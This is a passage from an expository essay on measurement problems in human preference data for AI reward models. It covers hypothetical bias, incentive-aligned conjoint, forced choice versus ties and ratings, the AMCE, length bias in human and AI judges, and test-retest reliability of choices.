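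The figure is lower for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods such as conjoint analysis overstated real values by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Marketing textbooks had recommended conjoint analysis over asking people for a price, on the grounds that choosing among products is more like shopping. Murphy and colleagues had also found less bias in studies that used choices.

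The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers classify questions differently. Murphy and colleagues count questions such as "would you pay $20 for this?" as choices, along with referendums and conjoint analysis, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count them as direct questions. The earlier result may therefore be due in good part to yes-or-no questions about price, and neither paper gives much reason to think that comparing two options protects against hypothetical bias merely because it is a choice.

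Haghani and colleagues looked at choice experiments alone and found 57 studies that compared hypothetical answers with more realistic ones.

| Field | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | Strong evidence of bias in 11 |
| Health | 10 | Little or no bias in 7 |
| Transport | 14 | No significant bias in only 2 |

The health row looks better than it should because its seven favorable studies include the Welsh one on new medicines, whose models correctly predicted 64% of the real decisions. The benchmarks also vary a lot. Most of the comparisons matched a questionnaire with a laboratory task that had some real consequence, and only seven used behavior that researchers observed without influencing it.

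For reward modeling, it is more useful to know which estimates are biased. Haghani and colleagues report that many studies found bias in how much people would pay in total, or in how many would buy at all, but not in how they traded one attribute against another. In an early experiment by Lusk and Schroeder, shoppers making hypothetical choices were much too willing to buy a steak, but were about right on how much extra they would pay for a better one.

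The arithmetic of conjoint shows how this can happen. Researchers estimate the utility of each attribute, of each price and of buying nothing. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price p at which

utility of the product + utility of paying p ≥ utility of buying nothing

In an invented example, a plain steak gives a buyer 5 units of utility, better quality adds 1, each dollar spent subtracts half a unit, and buying nothing gives 0. The buyer would pay up to $10 for the plain steak and $12 for the better one. In a survey, keeping imaginary money may be unattractive, so buying nothing gives −1. Both amounts then rise by $2, to $12 and $14, but the premium for quality is still $2.

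Like the Swiss respondents' leniency, this error cancels out when people have to pick one of two responses. But the transport studies found a different kind of bias. Most of these studies offered no way to opt out, and they usually measured a trade-off, how much money people would give up to save time. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the value people put on avoiding an unexpected wait was only 70% as high when the wait was hypothetical as when it was real, presumably because reading about a delay is less annoying than sitting through one.

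A study of food additives by Aoki and colleagues is even closer to the cover letter example. Information about health risks affected choices more when they were hypothetical, and information about taste affected them more when people had to buy the food and eat it. Similarly, an annotator choosing between honest and pleasant feedback may give honesty more weight than they would if something depended on the choice.

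### Making one choice real

Market researchers have a remedy that doesn't require them to sell every product in the survey. Ding, Grewal and Liechty introduced it in 2005 under the name of incentive-aligned conjoint. It has three steps:

1. The researcher tells participants in advance that one of their choices, drawn at random, will be carried out.
2. They work through an ordinary series of choices among products with different attributes and prices.
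3. The researcher draws one of the choices, and the participant buys whatever she picked there, at the price shown.

Any choice might be the one that counts, so participants do best to treat each as if it were the only one. Ding and colleagues tested the method with food, and it predicted choices left out of the analysis better than ordinary conjoint did. Wlömert and Eggers later used a version of it for a new music streaming service, and it predicted what the same people did five months after the launch better than hypothetical answers did.

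The basic design needs a real product for every option a participant might pick. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, needed only one, an iPod package. The researcher uses a participant's choices to infer what the package is worth to her, then draws a price at random. She buys the package at that price only if the inferred value is at least as high. Suppose the package is worth $180 to her. If her answers imply $140 and the price is $150, she misses a purchase she wanted. If they imply $220 and the price is $200, she has to overpay. Honest answers are therefore her best strategy, and Ding found that answers collected this way predicted purchases substantially better than those from the standard procedure.

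People find that procedure hard to follow, so Dong, Ding and Huber (2010), in *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments*, proposed another for products that exist in several versions. The researcher infers how the participant would rank the versions and gives her the top-ranked one. Choices made under this procedure also predicted substantially better than hypothetical choices. *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* confirmed the advantage of incentive alignment in three product categories, in tests right after the task and two weeks later.

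Some errors come from the difficulty of the task, and higher stakes can't remove those. Luchini and Watson ran an experiment in which they set the monetary value of each option, so every question had a right answer. Participants often failed to choose the option worth the most, and paying them for choosing it didn't make their answers more reliable.

When researchers can't give respondents what they choose, they often rely on instructions, such as a "cheap talk" script that explains hypothetical bias and asks respondents to answer as if the choice were real. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of such methods and found them effective overall, though unevenly. They recommend using at least one as standard practice. An annotation project could include a cheap talk script by adding one paragraph to its guidelines.

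### Believing that the answer counts

A respondent can have something at stake without receiving a product. In a survey about a new park, for example, she may think that the city will act on the results. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, call a question consequential if the respondent cares about the possible results and thinks her answer may influence them. Standard economic theory predicts that a rational respondent will then use her answer to get the result she wants. If she doesn't care about any of the possible results, or thinks her answer can't influence them, the question is inconsequential and the theory makes no prediction about how she will answer.

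How small can that influence be? Let q be the chance that her answer decides between outcomes A and B, and let v be what each is worth to her. If she prefers A, her expected gain from saying so is:

q × (v(A) − v(B))

Her expected gain from answering truthfully is positive whenever q, the chance that her answer decides the outcome, is above zero. Even a tiny chance therefore gives her a reason to be truthful, but it may not give her a reason to be careful. If the better outcome is worth $50 more to her and q is one in 10,000, her expected gain is half a cent, and few people would read two long documents closely for that.

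Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested the idea in a field experiment on public goods. Some participants made financially binding choices, others made choices with no direct financial consequences, and further groups fell in between. The results suggest that surveys can elicit truthful answers if respondents think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This condition is stricter than the formula implies, possibly because answering takes effort.

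Whether people answer truthfully also depends on how their answers are turned into a decision. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you like less can never help you. With three options, it can help to vote for something other than your favorite. If 40% of voters favor A, 35% B and 25% C, supporters of C who prefer B to A can stop A from winning by voting for B. In this respect, a comparison between two responses is a good format.

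A reward model combines thousands of comparisons into one decision about how a system should behave, so a strategic annotator will think about that decision instead of the pair in front of her. Graded answers also let her influence the result by exaggerating. Suppose a project averages three grades from −3 to 3, with negative grades favoring response 1, and the other two annotators answer 1 and 2. She thinks response 1 is slightly better. An honest −1 makes the average 0.67, but an exaggerated −3 lowers it to 0. If the project used the median instead, the result would be 1 either way, and she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

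*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a system she likes better by answering as though she had different preferences, whatever data the other annotators provide. A weaker version of the requirement allows a small gain from such answers. The requirement matters most for annotators who care how the model turns out, since the greater risk with those who only want to finish the batch is that they won't try.

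### Who has something at stake?

The same click can come from people with very different reasons to get it right.

| Who chooses | Has to live with the response? | Can influence something she cares about? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator, someone else's prompt | No | Rarely | Haste, or guessing what the checks reward |
| Volunteer on a public comparison site | Only if she needed the answer | Slightly, through the ranking | Idle or partisan votes |
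| User, own question | Partly | Perhaps, through the rest of the conversation | Clicking to get back to work |

The developer can at least pay the first of these people to be careful. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bonus for annotators who do well on "golden questions", hidden test items with a clear answer. These are the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In an experiment with 90 people on the survey platform Prolific, scores on the golden questions predicted accuracy on the other items better than scores on obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option.

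A bonus of this sort helps by making annotators more attentive, but they can earn it without caring which response they would want to use. The checks also reward agreement with a model that learned from earlier annotators. That does no harm on pairs where one answer is garbled, but if the developer used such checks on questions of tone, annotators would have a reason to give the usual answer instead of their own.

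The form of the bonus also matters. If it is all or nothing, annotators can reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. In the theoretical model of *How Humans Help LLMs*, with n checked answers, the developer's loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus, and in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily with measured quality. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the loss to a little under half with the all-or-nothing bonus, and to a quarter when pay rises with quality.

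For questions without a right answer, a method called Bayesian truth serum could reward honesty more directly. Haghani and colleagues describe its use in survey research, where each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose annotators expect 20% of their colleagues to choose the blunt reply about the letter, and 30% do. Those who chose it score well even though they are in the minority. This helps when people change their answers to look good or fit in, but not when an annotator is sincere but wrong about what she would do with her own letter.

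Volunteers are harder to assess because the records of their votes look the same whatever their motives. On a public comparison site such as Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site uses the votes to rank models publicly. A visitor with a real problem has a reason to judge the answers well. Someone who typed a riddle to see what would happen has much less at stake, and an enthusiast who recognizes her favorite model's style has a reason to vote for it even if the other answer is better.

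A user choosing between two answers to her own question seems closest to the ideal. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study the ChatGPT feature that occasionally asks users to do this. They point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to judge carefully, and that the company can't slip test items into their conversations. Less also depends on the choice than it seems, because the user already has both answers on her screen and can use either, or parts of both.

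Cai and Li propose having a stronger and a weaker model write the two answers, and tracking how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. By the same coin-flipping formula, if attentive users would pick that answer 70% of the time and a user picks it 60% of the time, that user's η is 0.5. The company can then drop users whose η is low.

The method needs an outside estimate of that 70%, because a fully attentive user facing a 60% advantage produces the same record as a mostly careless one facing a 100% advantage. More seriously, it can mistake unusual taste for inattention. A user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers, and picks them half the time for good reasons, produces the same record as someone choosing at random. When the advantage differs between users, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts, which would help if people with similar prompts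 had similar tastes.

### A task in which the annotator has to use the response

All this work on annotation is about getting people to pay attention or report honestly. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned whether people comparing AI responses must use the one they choose. The size of hypothetical bias in preference data is therefore unknown, and the figures of 21% and 35% can't be used to estimate it because they were measured in money.

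A researcher could feasibly run such an experiment by recruiting people who have a cover letter to send that week. Each participant would compare a dozen pairs of replies about other people's letters, as an ordinary annotator would. The replies would vary at random in bluntness and length. Half the participants would do this for a flat fee. The other half would know that the researcher will use a model fitted to their twelve choices to select which of several unseen replies they receive about their own letter, and that they will have an hour to revise the letter with only that reply for help. This design adapts the ranking method of Dong, Ding and Huber. It also avoids the problem with ChatGPT's comparisons, because participants haven't already read the reply they stand to lose.

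To test how well each set of choices predicts what people pick for themselves, everyone would then submit a second document of their own, see the opening lines of two replies, and receive the rest of only the one they pick. If the choices made with something at stake predicted these picks better than those made for a flat fee, the difference would measure how much accuracy the flat-fee choices lacked. Reliably detecting an increase from 60% to 70% of picks predicted correctly would take about 350 people per group.

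The design suits only requests whose answers people can put to use soon, such as letters, recipes or small programs. It would not help with the goldfish poem, and it should not be used for medical questions, because some participants would have to follow bad advice.

Suppose people with a letter to send choose gentle replies much more often than the flat-fee group does. The ordinary annotations would then be a biased prediction of what users choose. A developer might still want to train on them if she thought people judge feedback more sensibly when the letter isn't theirs.

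## What changes when people are forced to choose?

Even an annotator who will use the response she picks may find that neither button matches what she thinks. She may like both responses about her cover letter equally, or expect that using either would lose her the interview. In both cases, a forced choice records a win for one response and a loss for the other.

Forcing a choice still has advantages. People who can accept every option often do, as in the Swiss citizenship survey. A tie button similarly lets annotators avoid reading two long answers closely. Forcing a choice also makes people face trade-offs. Most people want feedback to be both honest and kind, and on a rating scale they can give an honest reply and a kind one the same high mark. If they have to pick one, they show which quality matters more to them in that case. Choices also don't depend on how people use a rating scale,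 where one annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9.

Forced choices don't record indifference, dislike of both options or strength of preference. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) ran into this problem in a pilot study, where people struggled to rank one reasonable response above another consistently. It concluded that people often see reasonableness as something a response either has or lacks, and switched to a yes-or-no question. Forced choices are still in use, however. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students made six choices about each of 60 pairs of stories, on qualities such as authenticity and narrative complexity, and could not call a tie.

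A plain forced choice gives strong and slight preferences equal weight, which loses useful information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favored the same response in 74% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better", but in only 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

### How indifferent people can pick the winner

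Suppose 100 annotators compare a short reply with a long one. Thirty prefer the short reply. The other 70 have no preference but have to choose one, and 80% of them choose the long reply, perhaps because it looks like more work went into it. The long reply gets 56 votes. The short one gets 44, made up of the 30 who prefer it and 14 who have no preference.

A Bradley-Terry reward model would score the long reply higher by ln(56/44), or 0.24, and training would push the system toward longer replies. Yet nobody in the group prefers the long reply. If the developer gave everyone the short one, 30 people would be better off and nobody worse off.

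The problem comes from the way the indifferent annotators lean. If they had flipped coins, the short reply would still have won, by 65 to 35. More generally, suppose a share c of annotators care and all of them prefer the short reply, while the rest pick the long one with probability b. The long reply wins if:

(1 − c) × b > 1/2

When b is 0.8, this happens whenever fewer than 37.5% of annotators care.

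People who pick the longer reply four times in five when forced to choose may have a slight preference for it, which forcing has revealed. Or they may take length as a sign of effort without wanting to receive the longer reply themselves. We can't tell which from their choices alone, but asking how much they would mind getting the other reply would help.

### What a tie button adds

If the same 100 people could also declare a tie, and used that option as intended, 30 would choose the short reply, 70 would declare a tie and nobody would choose the long one. The result would then depend on how the developer treats ties. Many developers discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs with similar responses. Discarding the 70 ties here would leave 30 votes, all for the short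 reply, and no sign that most people don't mind either way.

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to handle ties decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences, and declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold. Their formula for a win is:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + ν e^s(B))

The chance that B wins has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When ν = 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A larger ν makes ties more common.

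Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to depend only on their scores, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. He therefore left that ratio alone and added a separate term for ties:

P(tie) = 2ν√(e^s(A) e^s(B)) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + 2ν√(e^s(A) e^s(B)))

Ties are most likely when the two scores are equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this as a gated model, in which one step determines whether there is a tie and, if there isn't, the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule determines the winner. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't separate into these two steps, because its threshold also affects which option wins when there is no tie.

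Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good responses tie half the time, which makes ν 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1 in Davidson's. With those values, the example gives the following results.

| Recorded answers | Method | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 44 short, 56 long | Bradley-Terry | Long ahead by 0.24 |
| 30 short, 70 ties | Bradley-Terry, with a tie as half a win for each | Short ahead by 0.62 |
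| 30 short, 70 ties | Rao-Kupper | Short ahead by 0.69 |
| 30 short, 70 ties | Davidson | Short ahead by 1.24 |

The sizes of these gaps aren't directly comparable because each formula converts a gap into probabilities differently, but every method that uses the ties puts the short reply first. The crude rule of counting a tie as half a win for each reply has some theory behind it. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Davidson's model ranks options in a balanced tournament exactly as a league table does with two points for a win and one for a tie.

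In training, a recorded win pushes two scores apart, while a recorded tie pulls them together. Chen and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When they added closely matched pairs to ordinary DPO and named a winner for each, the model's translations and summaries got worse. They avoided this decline when they labeled the same pairs as ties and used either of two DPO extensions that handle ties.

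However, no person had judged those pairs to be ties. They were translations that an automatic metric scored nearly equally, and summaries that a trained model scored alike. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports the same limitation and attributes this to the time and expense of collecting human comparisons with ties. These studies therefore show that training can use ties, but not what annotators mean by them.

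"About the same" could mean that both replies are good, that both are bad, or that each is better in its own way and the annotator can't decide. The formulas treat all three alike. Separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad" would distinguish the first two cases, but they would also give a bored annotator more options to pick without reading the replies.

### How a third option changes the answer

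Researchers can test whether leaving out an option affects the results by randomly assigning people to a task with or without it. Miller and Ziegler (2022) designed such a test for news stories, in which some respondents have to choose one story from each pair and others may abstain. The best-known test of this kind is about self-driving cars.

In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), 2.3 million visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about whom a car should kill when it can't save everyone. They could only choose whether the car stayed on course or swerved. A conjoint analysis of their choices found preferences for saving the young over the old, women over men, and high-status people over low-status people.

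Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that forcing people to choose had created some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, such as whether a car should kill men to save women or the reverse. Half had to choose, and 87.7% of them saved the women. The others could also say that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would put saving women ahead by 1.96 in log-odds, even though only about 2% of people took either side when they could choose equal treatment.

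In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the Moral Machine team, object to the wording of the options. Only the first two mention killing. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third just as accurately, but sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study, they worded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

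They also defend forced choice as a way to measure how people weigh priorities against each other. Each of their scenarios varied at least two features, so people who thought age shouldn't count could ignore it and decide based on another feature. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. They accept, though, that nobody could directly state a preference for equality.

After making their choices, 585,531 visitors also used sliders to say how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, where the choices had shown only weak preferences, but not for age, where users still favored the young. The slider settings clearly contradicted the choices only for social status, where the choices had favored people of high status. This general agreement is weaker support for forced choice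 than it appears, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own earlier choices. People who adjusted it only a little would have seemed to confirm those choices.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the "equally" option with rules that a car could follow: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants chose the impartial rule 90% of the time when the victims differed in gender and 74% when they differed in status, but only 41% when they differed in age. Bigman and Gray had found 77% and 61% support for ignoring age in their two studies.

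For gender, most people wanted the option that the forced choice left out, however the researchers worded it. For age, what the majority wants depends on the wording. A tie button for AI responses also needs careful wording, since different people may choose "about the same", "both are good" and "no preference".

Forcing people to choose can also change which option does best. Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, found that letting consumers choose nothing reduced the relative share of options that were average in every respect. People can avoid a hard decision by picking a safe all-rounder or by declining to choose, so forcing a choice may push them toward the all-rounder. If annotators behave similarly, forced comparisons may favor a bland reply with no obvious weakness over one that is excellent in some ways and poor in others.

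### Why the AMCE isn't a direct measure of preference

The usual summary of a forced-choice conjoint experiment, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), can misrepresent people's preferences even when everyone has a clear preference. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the AMCE measures how an attribute changes a profile's chance of being selected, not how much people like the attribute.

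Suppose incumbents beat newcomers in 80% of the contests between them, and the researcher makes each candidate an incumbent or a newcomer by flipping a coin. In half the contests, both candidates are then of the same type. An incumbent wins 80% of the time against a newcomer and 50% against another incumbent, since one of the two has to win, which makes 65% overall. A newcomer wins 20% and 50%, or 35% overall. The AMCE is the difference:

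0.65 − 0.35 = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30

If voters choose an incumbent over a challenger four times in five, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of incumbency is 30 points, which a reader could easily mistake for a mild preference. The AMCE of a two-level attribute can't exceed 50 points, even if everybody always chooses the same level. With four equally common levels the limit is 75, so an attribute can look more important just because the researcher gave it more levels.

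When an attribute has three or more levels, the AMCE also depends on how common each level is. Suppose people choose a warm reply over a neutral one 60% of the time, and choose either over a rude one 90% of the time. If the three tones are equally common, the AMCE of warm compared with neutral is 6.7 points. If 80% of replies are rude and the rest are split evenly between warm and neutral, the AMCE falls to 2 points even though people's preferences are the same, because they choose warm and neutral replies equally often over rude ones. Ganter calls these compositional effects and proposes another measure, the average component preference, which uses only pairs that differ on the attribute and measures how far people's choices depart from 50%.

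The AMCE is still the right measure of how a trait affects a candidate's chances against a particular field of opponents. But Ganter reviewed 61 forced-choice conjoint articles in six political science journals and found none that asked purely this kind of question, though almost all of them used the AMCE.

A reward model partly avoids this problem because it fits the difference between the two responses in each pair. If a trait wins 80% of the pairs that differ in it and nothing else matters, the fitted gap is ln 4, or 1.39, however many other pairs share the trait. Anyone who summarizes a preference dataset by comparing overall win rates, say for responses with and without bullet points, will still run into Ganter's problem. But neither his measure nor the reward model's gap can separate real preferences from tie-breaking. In the example with 70 indifferent annotators, the average component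 preference for the long reply is 6 points above zero, although nobody prefers it.

### Ratings and rankings instead of choices

Researchers could also ask for ratings, which let people give two options the same score. In *Changing the lens*, Treger (2025) notes that many conjoint studies use or report only forced choices, although methodologists discuss both forced choices and ratings. Treger treats the results as depending on which outcome and which quantity researchers choose.

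Asking people to choose rather than rate sometimes makes little difference, at least to averages. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) had 2,837 people choose between two candidates for the US House of Representatives, or rank four or six of them. Participants also rated each candidate from 0 to 100. The average marginal component effects (AMCEs) from forced choices correlated at 0.92 with those from the ratings, so both formats showed much the same preferences for candidates' attributes.

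Forced choices captured much less about individuals. Within each person's answers, the correlation between choices and ratings was 0.47. The correlation with ratings rose to 0.60 when people ranked four candidates and 0.65 when they ranked six, because a ranking can show that someone likes one candidate a little less than the favorite and another a lot less.

Rankings are also efficient, because someone who ranks four candidates settles six pairwise comparisons. Compared with pairwise choices, ranking four candidates cut the standard errors of the AMCEs by 42% and ranking six cut them by 55%, while the AMCEs themselves hardly changed. Part of the gain comes from showing people more candidates, but rankings were still more precise when Robinson and colleagues held the number of candidates constant. Ranking took longer, but it gave 32% to 42% more precision per minute.

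These advantages may not carry over fully to AI responses. Ranking worked less well in another of their experiments, on federal budgets, where it took people over two minutes longer than forced choice and didn't improve predictions. Four long answers about tax law are probably more like four budgets than four short candidate profiles. Participants also had to put the candidates in strict order, so rankings force a choice as pairs do. An annotator who is indifferent between two responses still has to put one above the other, and may again go by length.

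### Choosing or scoring AI responses: human judges

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover found that ratings of AI responses and pairwise choices between them often implied opposite preferences. Their human annotators gave denser responses higher ratings, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two responses directly. Density, a surface feature, therefore influenced the ratings more than the choices in that study.

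Lawyers did better with comparisons in a more recent experiment, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An AI model wrote legal documents under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work, and 51 practicing lawyers judged them. For some tasks, the lawyers chose between two documents, with no ties allowed. For others, they scored each document against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that legal experts wrote.

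| | Pairwise choice | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, pooling the lawyers | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Two documents of different quality got the same mark on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Many of these ties occurred even though the instructions had created a difference between the documents. This is good evidence that forcing lawyers to choose can reveal something they don't express in detailed scores, although these rubrics may have missed the qualities that the instructions varied.

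But the better documents were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons, in which the worse document was rewritten to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points above 50%, leaving the lawyers' choices only slightly ahead of the rubrics. Length may have affected the rubric scores too. A longer legal document can also be better because it covers more exceptions, and the experiment can't separate a preference for length from a preference for thoroughness.

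Experts also agree more when they compare two items than when they rate each separately. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and comparisons produced more agreement in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality. The improvement was largest for overall quality, which is also the vaguest thing to rate. Agreement alone doesn't show that the experts were judging the right thing, though, since annotators who all choose the longer reply also agree perfectly.

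### Choosing or scoring AI responses: AI judges

AI judges are easier to test than people because researchers can show them the same response in many versions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses each of four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its factual content. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

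Letting these model judges declare a tie made little difference. When two responses followed all the instructions equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When asked to compare the same responses, with a tie explicitly allowed, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

Scores that are too coarse to show a difference could look stable, but that doesn't explain the whole result. In another test, one response followed all its formatting instructions and the other broke some. When the faulty response sounded assertive, separate scores still favored the correct one, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions.

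More recent work finds a similar preference for longer text. Four AI judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had to choose between summaries and grade how strongly they preferred the winner. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) examines tie-breaking directly. When human annotators called a pair a tie and the AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

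The Spanish figure is almost as high as the 80% in the invented example, where the long reply won with 56 votes. With the average figure, the long reply would get 48 votes and narrowly lose. A developer who replaces annotators with AI judges could therefore reverse the result, even if the two groups differ only in how they break ties.

Yet Yang and colleagues found that pairwise choice beat rubric scores for all eight AI models they tested on the legal documents, which seems to contradict Tripathi and colleagues. The results may differ because the better legal documents were longer, so a judge that favored length would often have been right. Tripathi and colleagues, by contrast, gave the assertive tone to the worse response, which misled judges that favored confidence. On this reading, direct comparison makes AI judges more sensitive to small differences of every kind, which helps only if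 those differences correlate with quality in the data being judged.

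## Do people give the same answer twice?

An annotator who always picks the longer of two equally good replies is predictable, but another, shown the same two replies about a cover letter, might pick the blunt one before lunch and the gentle one after. Researchers can measure how often this happens by showing people the same pair twice. The share who choose the same reply both times is called intra-respondent reliability. It would be 50% if everyone chose at random and 100% if everyone repeated their first choice.

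Few AI preference datasets can show whether people give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports that most surveys of this kind ask each question only once, so nobody can tell whether the participants would have answered differently on another day. Political scientists have much better data on how stable people's answers are.

### The same choice, moments later

Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint experiments, on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigration, with new respondents. Each of 3,289 Americans took part in two of them. After five forced choices, respondents saw the first one again with the left and right options swapped. Depending on the experiment, between 73.0% and 80.7% picked the same option again. The average was 77%, about halfway between random choice and perfect consistency.

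These respondents had only moments to change their minds, and the researchers had already dropped people who failed an attention check. Nobody seems to have noticed the repetition, since none of the 9,472 respondents across all the paper's surveys reported seeing the same question twice.

The averages were much more consistent than individual people's answers. The eight experiments had produced 170 estimates of how much an attribute matters, and in the median experiment the new estimates correlated at 0.9 with the originals. Collecting a dataset again can therefore give the same overall results, even though about a quarter of the people would contradict themselves.

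People answer simpler questions more consistently. In another survey, the researchers asked people to choose between candidates and also asked them directly about party and policy, then asked everything again about a week later. People repeated 79.5% of their choices between candidates and 86.7% to 97.4% of their answers to the direct questions, probably because choosing between candidates, like choosing between AI responses, involves trade-offs.

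### How swapped answers shrink a preference

Suppose everyone has a definite preference about a pair, but each recorded choice has a probability t of being the opposite of it. This t is the swapping error. Two answers from the same person match if both are right or both are wrong:

reliability = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (1 − √(2 × reliability − 1)) / 2

A reliability of 0.75 means that 25% of people contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. This gives an error rate, t, of about 0.146, so roughly one recorded choice in seven is wrong. The error rate is lower than 25% because only one of two contradictory answers can be wrong.

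If a share p of people prefer response A, the share recorded as choosing it is:

recorded share = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t = t + p(1 − 2t)

When researchers subtract one share from another, as they do to calculate an AMCE, the t at the front cancels and the true difference is multiplied by 1 − 2t. At a reliability of 0.75, this factor is 0.71, so a true effect of 10 points appears as 7. To correct for this, Clayton and colleagues estimate t from the repeated question and divide each effect by 1 − 2t.

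The table shows what the same error does to Bradley-Terry score gaps.

| Share who prefer A | Recorded share | True gap | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 68% | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 85% | no limit | 1.76 |

This error, like random guessing by inattentive annotators, never turns a majority into a minority if t is below one half. It does little harm if t is the same for every pair and the developer only wants to know which of two responses more people prefer.

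The order of the scores can still change, because the error shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose a correct fact wins 90% of comparisons, and each of five stylistic touches, such as a friendly opening, wins 60%. With perfect recording, the fact adds 2.20 to a response's score and the five touches together add 2.03. With a t of 0.146, the fact adds 1.28 and the touches add 1.42. A reward model that learned each gap separately and added them up would score the stylish but mistaken response above the correct one.

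Error rates that differ between pairs are even more dangerous. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response C, but A is long and technical, so t is 0.30 for that pair. Suppose also that 75% prefer B to C, and that this pair is easy to judge, so t is only 0.05. The recorded shares are then 66% for A and about 73% for B. Without direct comparisons of A and B, a reward model would rank B above A.

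In conjoint experiments, reliability seems to vary little from pair to pair. Clayton and colleagues measured it for each of 48 pairs of news stories in two samples of people. The pairs with unusually low reliability in one sample were mostly different from those in the other. They also varied how complicated the options were and how much they differed from each other, and found no systematic effect on reliability except in very artificial cases.

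That is surprising, and it may not carry over to AI responses. One batch of annotations can pair a garbled answer with a good one and also pair two almost identical poems, so the differences between options vary far more than they do in a table of candidates' attributes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated strong preferences much more often than slight ones.

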